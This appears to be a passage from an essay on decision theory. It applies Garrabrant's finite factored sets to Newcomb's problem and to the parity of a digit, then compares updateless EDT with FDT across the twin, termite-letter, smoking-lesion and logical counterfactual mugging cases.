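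Suppose the modeller considers all ten digits equally likely. "L is less than 7" then has probability 70% and "L is more than 5" has probability 40%. If the claims were independent, both would be true with probability 28%, but only the digit 6 satisfies both, so the probability is 10%. The obvious proofs of both claims first establish that L is 6, so they overlap almost completely. The measure correctly identifies the claims as dependent, but it can't show that each makes the other less likely. It may therefore be enough for drawing a graph but not for calculating expected utility, because a predictor who rewards one-boxing and a predictor who punishes it could have equally long proofs in common with the agent.

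### Factored sets

Pearl's method for inferring causes starts with a list of variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that choosing this list already takes knowledge of the world. He starts with a finite set of possible worlds and some facts about independence, and considers every variable definable on that set. Many of these variables are functions of others, as Q is of L. Garrabrant's method is designed to handle such variables, which Pearl's can't do without experimental data.

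A factorization describes each world by a unique combination of independent features, called factors, as a row and a column describe a square on a chessboard. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

Newcomb's problem shows how the inference works. Let A be the act, B the prediction, and V = 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 60% of people take one box and the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice they make. A and V are then independent, so their histories share no factors. B and V together determine A, so every factor in A's history is in the history of B or V, and therefore in B's. By the same argument, B's history contains all of V's, which has at least one factor because V isn't constant. B's history therefore contains all of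 A's and at least one more factor, so the act comes before the prediction in the inferred order, although the predictor moved first.

The conclusion depends on the 60% figure. If exactly half of the people took one box, B and V would also be independent, and the same argument would put the prediction before the act. Garrabrant's central theorem links his factors to independence that holds for any probabilities assigned to them. A modeller with only one set of probabilities therefore has to assume that an independence isn't a coincidence.

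The order also doesn't show that one variable affects another. If the agent's upbringing C fully determines her act A, then A and C always have the same value and so the same history, and the act still comes before the prediction. A causal theorist can accept this order and still take both boxes.

For the digit L and its parity Q, let the possible worlds be the ten digits. Any factors that fix L also fix Q, so Q can never come after L. If the digits are equally likely, Q is independent of the remainder when L is divided by 5, and the argument above then puts Q strictly before L, which reverses the arrow in Q := L mod 2.

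Garrabrant also defines a way to build a world by taking some factors from one world and the rest from another. This gives do(Q = 1) a definite result, which depends on the factorization. If the factors are parity and the remainder on division by 5, changing the parity of 6 gives 1, because 1 is the odd digit with the same remainder. If the factors are parity and position in the list of pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9, changing the parity of 6 gives 7. If all digits are equally likely, both factorizations fit the probabilities. A set of ten elements has 15,121 factorizations.

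Garrabrant's results require finite sets, and he doesn't know whether any procedure can always decide if a given order follows from a given list of independences. To use the method for mathematics, the modeller would also have to include worlds in which 678 × 987 ends in 7. The probabilities of those worlds would have to come from some state of ignorance, because the factored set only organises the probabilities it is given.

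### Doing without the arrows

An agent who evaluates rules by conditioning, before updating on anything she has observed, needs no arrows between mathematical facts at all:

```
choose the r that maximises E(U | R_A = r)
```

This is updateless EDT, the substitute for FDT that MacDermott and colleagues suggest. Like FDT, it cooperates with a twin and refuses to pay the sender of the termite letter. It also handles Drescher's problem without the agent having to decide whether the digit of π is upstream or downstream of her choice. Before she sees the million, her rule gives her no evidence about the digit, so one-boxing is worth $900,100 and two-boxing $101,000.

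The smoking lesion case is less clear. If an agent's rule is evidence that she has the lesion, updateless EDT tells her not to smoke because of a correlation she can't affect. Hebbar takes no position on whether such a case is possible, or on what EDT recommends in it. The answer may depend on whether the agent knows her own algorithm, and on which part of it she considers herself to be.

Another doubtful case is the agent who proves, early in life, that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. To keep the money, she has to evaluate her rules from a point before she found the proof. Hebbar considers the argument that she would have committed at that point to not burning the money, even though she had not yet heard of updateless theories. One could also accept that she should burn it.

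A similar question arises when a predictor asks an agent for $1,000 because a digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have given her $1,000,000, provided it predicted that she would pay in the odd case. Before she works out the digit, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Afterwards, it costs her $1,000. Updateless EDT recommends paying only if she evaluates the policy from a state of mathematical ignorance, and someone has to specify which state. Updateless EDT therefore shares one of the main difficulties of the logical arrows. Hebbar's FDT has the same problem, so this case doesn't favour either theory.

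Updateless EDT can also have EDT's problem with acts that the agent is sure, or nearly sure, she won't perform. She can avoid this problem by evaluating rules while sufficiently uncertain about her own output.

Whether the arrows are worth the trouble depends partly on what one wants from a decision theory. Hebbar wants it to give the right answer for the right reason, but is unsure whether the right reasons are evidential or causal. A commenter objected that Hebbar's post nevertheless compares theories mainly by their verdicts. Someone who would keep the $10 because burning it wouldn't save her life has a causal reason. Updateless EDT replaces that reason with a commitment she never made. If she finds the commitment just as convincing, she has little use for a graph of mathematical facts.
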